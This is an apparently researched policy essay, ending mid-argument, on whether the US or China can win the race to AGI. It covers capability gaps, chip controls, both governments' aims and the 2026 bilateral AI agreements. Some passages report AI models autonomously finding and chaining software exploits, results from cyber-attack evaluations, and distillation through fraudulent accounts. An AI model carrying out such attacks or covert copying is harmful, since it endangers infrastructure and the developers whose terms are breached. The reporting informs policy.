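# Can the United States or China win the race to AGI, or only manage it, and what could monitoring achieve?

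## What is the race to AGI, and how far apart are the two countries?

The race to AGI is the competition to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. The competitors are companies, and nearly all the leading ones are in the United States or China, so people commonly speak of a race between the two countries, whether or not both governments see it as one. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI clearly outperforms the best human experts at almost every task. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of military decisions "that SI makes", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he was referring to AI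 in general.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI.

There is no agreed test for AGI, so the race has no clear finish line. Current models are very uneven. In July 2026, one Chinese model beat the leading American ones at building web pages but failed every attempt at the most serious kind of software break-in. Honest judges could disagree about whether such a system, or a much better one, counted as AGI. If one country announced that it had won, its rival could dispute the claim. Analysts measure the lead, which is how many months earlier one country reached a given level of capability than the other. This does not measure how far either country still is from AGI.

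### How developers make a frontier model, and why states count chips

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer feeds it huge amounts of text, code and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the data a little better. Further training, on tasks whose answers people or programs can grade, teaches the model to answer questions or carry out work. Skilled researchers choose the design and training methods, largely by experimenting on smaller models first. All of this requires many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that need a large and steady supply of power, and the finished model runs on the same kind of chips when it serves users. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research institute Epoch AI, points out that a company short of computing power is therefore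 at a disadvantage in experiments and in serving customers as well as in training.

Of these inputs, chips are the easiest for a state to count and restrict. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and researchers can change employers or countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) piece *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Jordan Schneider, founder of the ChinaTalk newsletter, argued in mid-2026 that data and algorithmic skill roughly even out between the two countries over time, and that a rival can steal a finished model's weights. He said that this leaves compute. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC needs. Power stations are also easy to count, but no foreign government can embargo China's electricity.

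### The gap in models

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate each model's ability, θᵢ, and each task's difficulty, δⱼ. CAISI modelled the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek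 V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than nine times in ten.

Epoch AI reached a similar result with a separate index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the gap diverged after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, contrary to the usual estimate that it was six to eight months behind.

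A week after the release, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, both government institutes, published different findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software engine behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, took the assessment to show a lag closer to six months in cyber capabilities. Schneider's figure for models in general was also about six months, down from 18 when ChatGPT came out.

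Estimates from autumn 2026 still differ by about a factor of two. In September, Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. For models the public can use, a gap of four to nine months seems a fair estimate for late 2026.

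Some widely quoted figures give the gap in per cent instead of months, which makes it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Earlier in the year, Stanford put the lead of Anthropic's top model over DeepSeek's at 2.7%. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites that figure as a sign that the two sides were about level. These percentages are differences in test scores, and on tests where the best models already answer nearly every question correctly, a few points can represent many months of progress.

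### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on who chooses the tests. V4 scored about as well as American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public tasks, which developers had less opportunity to train for. The table shows some of CAISI's scores as the percentage of tasks solved.

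| Test | Skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81 | 74 |
| PortBench (not public) | Translating programs between languages | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

The differences on the harder and less public tests are large, though the first row alone would suggest a tie. They are difficult to explain away, even though CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer and outside measurements do not confirm everything in its report. For example, CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas an index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted.

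Release dates also cause confusion. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 observed that GPT-5.6 Sol came out only seven days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 only 37 days before. If one takes the benchmarks at face value, the lag is a matter of weeks. According to the same essay, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a seven-month lead means handling tasks more than three times as long.

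Release dates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A forum comment from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the public gap was under two months. But Anthropic was already running a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February. The commenter guessed that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it, and so estimated the true gap at about six months. This is one person's rough estimate, but the same problem can affect any comparison of public models, including CAISI's eight-month estimate. That estimate would understate the American lead if American companies hold back more, or for longer, than Chinese ones do.

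The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The leading American models are closed, and users reach them only through the developer's interface. Comparisons of open with closed models therefore often serve as comparisons of China with the United States. The most careful of these, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The result covers only cyber skills, and it would miss any stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

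Finally, Chinese models may have gained some of their abilities through distillation, that is, by training on the outputs of American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and trained on the answers, as Osmonbekov reported. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Distillation should help most with the skills used in the copied answers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason why Kimi K3 is strong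 in general use but weak at exploiting software flaws. Distillation also makes the lag depend partly on what American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability from what Chinese labs derive from the United States, and ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

### The gap in compute

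The gap in compute is far larger, and the estimates agree better. The United States has 74% of the world's total, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Schneider's team estimated in mid-2026 that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much as the Chinese ecosystem could use, counting rented cloud capacity as well as chips. That would put China at 8 or 9% of the total. China is even further behind in chip production. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, in a May 2026 policy paper, cited an analysis which estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and was arguing for tighter controls, so it had reason to choose a low number, but Huawei would still be far behind if its true figure were twice as high.

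China is only months behind despite having a tenth of the compute. The usual explanations include distillation, smuggled or rented chips, and efficiency. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the compute needed for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each piece of text to all the others, by an order of magnitude. Training a model also takes much less compute than serving it to a large public, so a shortage may limit how many people and companies can use the best Chinese model more than it limits the model's quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument in the spring of 2025, predicting that Chinese models would draw level that year while the American advantage in total compute remained. That advantage has remained, but the prediction that Chinese models would draw level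 was premature at best.

### The US controls in force

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with several changes of direction. As of late November 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier.

Until November, US export rules governed where a chip went but not who used it, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting round the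 existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a tiny number by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The control still applies after the chips are delivered, so an operator that later takes on Chinese customers can breach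 it. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with US headquarters if they file monthly reports, and it also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The threshold's wording seems to allow a Chinese company to rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected data centres, which would be of little use for training one large model but could be quite useful for serving customers.

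### Do the controls slow China or build up its chip industry?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the best-known case against the controls. On a podcast in April he argued that China already had abundant compute, thanks to Huawei, and that by refusing to sell, the United States risked losing the contest over whose chips the world's AI runs on. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* that Huang contradicted himself by also saying Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better, since selling them better chips would speed up Chinese AI. Hashim credited the controls and Nvidia's dominance with giving the United States a tenfold advantage in compute, which he said had produced a lead of about seven months. He also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been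 money but the bans on advanced chips.

Good evidence shows that the controls keep compute scarce in China. People there report shortages, and the figures for total compute support them. The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. The lag has risen and fallen since 2023 with no clear upward trend, and nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done with free access to chips. Burke thinks scarcity pushed them towards efficient methods. In its paper, Anthropic forecasts a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closes the remaining loopholes, but Anthropic is an interested party, and the remote access loophole was closed only a few weeks ago.

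Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while the country tried to build its own supply, which he judged to be "many years behind". Few orders for a better chip that is legally on sale suggest that China wants independence enough to accept worse chips in the short run. If so, Huang's remedy might not work either, because offering more chips won't keep China dependent if it has decided to stop buying them. The controls can both give Huawei a protected home market and leave Chinese labs short of compute for years, and Huawei's output can grow quickly while shrinking as a share of Nvidia's. Which effect matters more depends a good deal on when AGI arrives. If it is two or three years away, a shortage now helps the United States a lot, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would come too late to matter much. If it is fifteen years away, Huang's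 worry is considerably more convincing.

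## Are both governments racing, and what have they agreed?

The gap of four to nine months is between companies. Whether the two governments are racing each other to AGI is a separate question, and the evidence on it consists of plans, budgets and speeches. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories and army, rather than to reach AGI, has less reason to hurry when its rival speeds up, and it gives up less by agreeing to limit the most advanced systems. The American argument for racing therefore depends on a claim about Chinese intentions as well as on measurements of Chinese models.

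### What Beijing is aiming at

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. The leaders promoted the use of AI across industry to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

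Evidence from early 2026 also suggests that China's government is not racing to AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published that spring, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI in different industries, mainly to raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The government also has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's compute. Because China has roughly a tenth as much compute as the United States, the government would almost certainly have to do so to run a serious AGI project of its own.

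Chinese scientists also disagree about the route to AGI more than their American counterparts do. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that larger language models, trained with more compute, will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, agrees with him. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's industrial base, its data from particular sectors and its large supply of mid-level engineers. China is also short of advanced chips, so it would be unwise to rely on compute alone.

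The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and days later Alibaba committed at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Transformer plays down such ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft has put into OpenAI. That comparison is rather unfair, because it matches one of the smaller Chinese developers with one of the largest American investments. Alibaba's budget is a better guide to what Chinese companies can spend, though still small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are putting into data centres.

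The state has also given the companies considerable help, whatever it calls the goal. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan. The newest evidence is the scarcity of H200 orders in November 2026, which is consistent with the government preparing for a long contest over compute, or only fearing embargoes.

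The official plans are weak evidence about anything secret, since the United States did not announce the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. They are better evidence about priorities, because local officials and state banks follow them. The two articles that make the case from these plans are not independent of each other, because Transformer's draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Both articles predate Kimi K3 and the autumn's summits, so they cannot show whether Beijing changed its mind in the second half of 2026.

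It seems likely that, until at least spring 2026, Beijing was not organising a national drive to AGI, but several Chinese companies were trying to build it with state help. This is only partly reassuring for American officials, because if Moonshot or DeepSeek built AGI, the Chinese government could take control of it even if it had not planned for AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would at some point recognise the importance of AGI, and China's present plans do not rule that out. Beijing's aims still matter a great deal for diplomacy, because a government that does not expect AGI soon should find it easier to accept limits on it.

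### How the race became Washington's way of speaking

Transformer traces American talk of an AI race to the State Council's 2017 plan. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

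In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls the following year. After the release of ChatGPT, some of its officials came to believe that AGI was close and might arrive suddenly. They also came to believe that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. These beliefs turned a general worry about Chinese technology into a race to build AGI first.

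President Trump's officials still spoke of a race, but they defined winning as getting the world to use American technology rather than reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", makes dominance its main goal, to be achieved chiefly through wide adoption of American products. Other officials drew harsher conclusions from the idea of a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

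Politicians in both parties talk about AI as a race. The Republican senator Ted Cruz has used the race to argue against European-style regulation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind in AI will fall behind in everything. In September 2026 Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Companies talk this way too. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it up with every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. By September 2026 even companies that were slowing down used the language of a race. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown, he warned that Chinese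 companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Judged by the test that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke apply to Beijing, Washington differs less from Beijing than the speeches suggest. Advisers have urged the US government to start a Manhattan Project for AGI, but private companies still do nearly all the work, and official strategy has concentrated on adoption, exports and military use. Both governments support companies that are trying to build AGI, and neither has published a plan to build it itself. The clearest difference is that American officials call this a race and Chinese officials mostly don't.

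### Does the talk create the race?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think that the word "race" is itself harmful. They describe a security dilemma, in which each state acts to protect itself, the other sees preparation for attack and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. When American officials justify investment by saying that China is racing to AGI, they may persuade Beijing that it needs to start. Each new round of spending then seems to confirm the original fears. Arbel and Tokson also argue that calling everything a race makes people overlook ordinary policy options, because safety rules and agreements look like ways of losing.

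There is a little direct evidence of such an effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, and it doesn't show that Chinese policy changed. If the security dilemma were operating strongly, Beijing would probably have centralised compute or named AGI as a target after the plan came out, but by spring 2026 it had done neither.

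The obvious reply is that the rivalry is real, whatever it is called, even if companies may profit from warning about it. The two countries have competing armies and a dispute over Taiwan, and AI well short of AGI is already useful for hacking and for choosing military targets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, told an audience in New York in November that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne reported that he later called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The critics concede much of this. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition inevitable for now.

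The reply is right about the rivalry, but people often use it to justify more than it supports. Ordinary rivalry is a good reason to protect model weights from theft, to watch what the other side is building and perhaps to restrict its chips. Accepting serious risks to reach AGI first is justified only if the rival is close to getting there and arriving second would be disastrous.

### Two races against an opponent who was behind

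American governments have twice raced hard against an opponent who turned out to be far behind. The first race was for the atomic bomb. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Refugee scientists feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and in June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, settled for modest support of reactor research. The Manhattan Project was only then getting under way, so the United States spent most of its $2 billion on the bomb after Germany had in effect dropped out.

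American intelligence officers learned this in November 1944, when they seized the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. The project did not slow down. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience once he knew there was no German bomb. The others continued, by then with the war against Japan in mind, and tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

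American fear of a "missile gap" began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. After photographs from the first spy satellites showed how few missiles there were, analysts cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure seems to have been about four. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

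In both cases the Americans mistook what an opponent could do for what it was doing. Both suggest that a large programme continues after the fear that started it has faded, because by then it has other purposes and many supporters. That is a reason to doubt that reassuring news about China would by itself slow American AI companies.

The fears in these cases were not necessarily foolish. In 1939 nobody outside Germany could know that its programme would stall, and losing that race would have been catastrophic. Rivals can also be stronger than they look. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought 1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. American officials know much more about Chinese AI capability than their predecessors knew about German physics or Soviet missiles, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. They are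 more likely to misjudge models that companies have not released, and what Beijing means to do with its AI.

### What the two governments have agreed

In their first commitment on AI, made in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to check compliance, and the statement covered no other use of AI.

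AI returned to the leaders' agenda under Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026 before December. Their summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The two governments did adopt the general formula of a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", which both have since used to frame their talks. Around that time they were also considering official discussions on AI, led by Bessent.

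Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the first agreements on AI itself. In talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, Bessent had focused on a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the results on the night of 25 September, and *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, followed a day later. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

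The two announcements match in substance but use different terms. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), Beijing's foreign ministry said it respected Trump's term and attached importance to it. But official Chinese texts have continued to use "AI". The table compares the wording of the two announcements and of the November meeting in Shenzhen.

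| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Channel (September) | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Human control (November) | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

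In September the difference was mostly in vocabulary, but it could cause trouble later because a treaty on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or only systems that do not yet exist, depending on whose definition applied.

The two sides also described the purpose of talking differently. In the talks on 24 September, Xi said that the countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This was almost certainly a complaint about chip controls. The ministry later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to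 drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a quick message might stop the victim from treating this as an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. Without an agreed trigger, the channel depends on each government being willing to report its own embarrassing incidents, and it would be least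 reliable when an incident involved a secret military system.

Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would have been the most substantial item so far, because it concerns how companies build and release AI. Neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's later remarks mentioned such an exchange. Trump said that he and Xi both thought some framework for AI, at least a minimal one, would be good. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), a report of his comments in the Danish newspaper B.T.

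On 20 November, Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions and gave two versions of it. In one, humans take part in "any" military decision that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would seem to forbid a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would allow thousands of them as long as a general had ordered the offensive. The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against safety risks and for human control of AI in general, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. As Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work. For now, it is best to treat it as an understanding that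 only one party has described in public.

None of these agreements limits development. Each country may still train any model it likes, on as many chips as it can get, and give it to its armed forces. None provides for inspection or any other form of verification, meaning a way to check compliance without relying on trust. The military understanding would be especially hard to verify, because an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it. The talks also did not settle the dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day the two leaders met.

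The talks are still worth taking seriously. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that their focus on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability between the countries more durable. Officials who have spent a year agreeing on what counts as an incident would be better prepared to negotiate something harder. But Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments value AI so highly for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe. The record of 2026 fits her view quite well, since every step so far has required the two sides to give up almost no capability.

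Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December, the main unresolved issue for that meeting appears to be tariffs, including a trade truce that the leaders extended in September by only two months. The United States is hosting the summit and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting than from the summit as a whole.

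## What would winning mean, and would a lead last?

The agreements of 2026 leave each country free to build the most capable AI it can, so the American case for racing still depends on what a winner would get. People who say the United States must win mean different things. Some mean only that an American company should build AGI before a Chinese one. Others want the country to stay a year or more ahead for as long as AI matters to national power. The most ambitious aim is a decisive strategic advantage over China.

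Reaching AGI first is worth little in itself, because a rival that gets there six months later has AGI as well. A lasting lead is worth more, but the leading country has to keep renewing it. Only a decisive strategic advantage would end the contest, and much of the urgency in American speeches seems to come from assuming that whoever reaches AGI first will get one.

### The case for a lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) is the fullest statement of the case. The Decoder pointed out that it was published on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest in which model capability matters most, though adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability also count.

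Anthropic's main fear is what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. Anthropic also thinks an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is its own model, Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure.

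The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies have time to set rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster and sells them cheaply abroad. The United States then has no security advantage from a technology it developed first.

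To get the longer lead, Anthropic would cut off the two workarounds it believes keep Chinese companies close. One is access to restricted chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The other is distillation, which Anthropic wants Congress to declare illegal. Anthropic would also tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and promote exports of American AI. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that the United States can control. The November rule on remote access has since addressed one of these gaps, at least on paper.

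Treasury Secretary Bessent has made both strong and modest claims for a US lead in AI. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). His later claim that a lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is much more modest, because it requires only that American defenders have better tools than the attackers.

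The September remarks make sense only if China could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is the danger, the United States needs to stay close enough to prevent it, but does not need such an advantage itself. Rough parity might be sufficient. Even most critics of the race accept this as a reason not to fall far behind, but it is a much weaker reason to take risks to get further ahead.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

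Another argument for a lead is that a company can slow down and test its models only if it is far ahead. Anthropic thinks a close race would also make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that an American lead matters for safety because Chinese labs take fewer precautions: as of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations.

A model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues formalizes this reasoning. Two teams compete, and each chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI is safe if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

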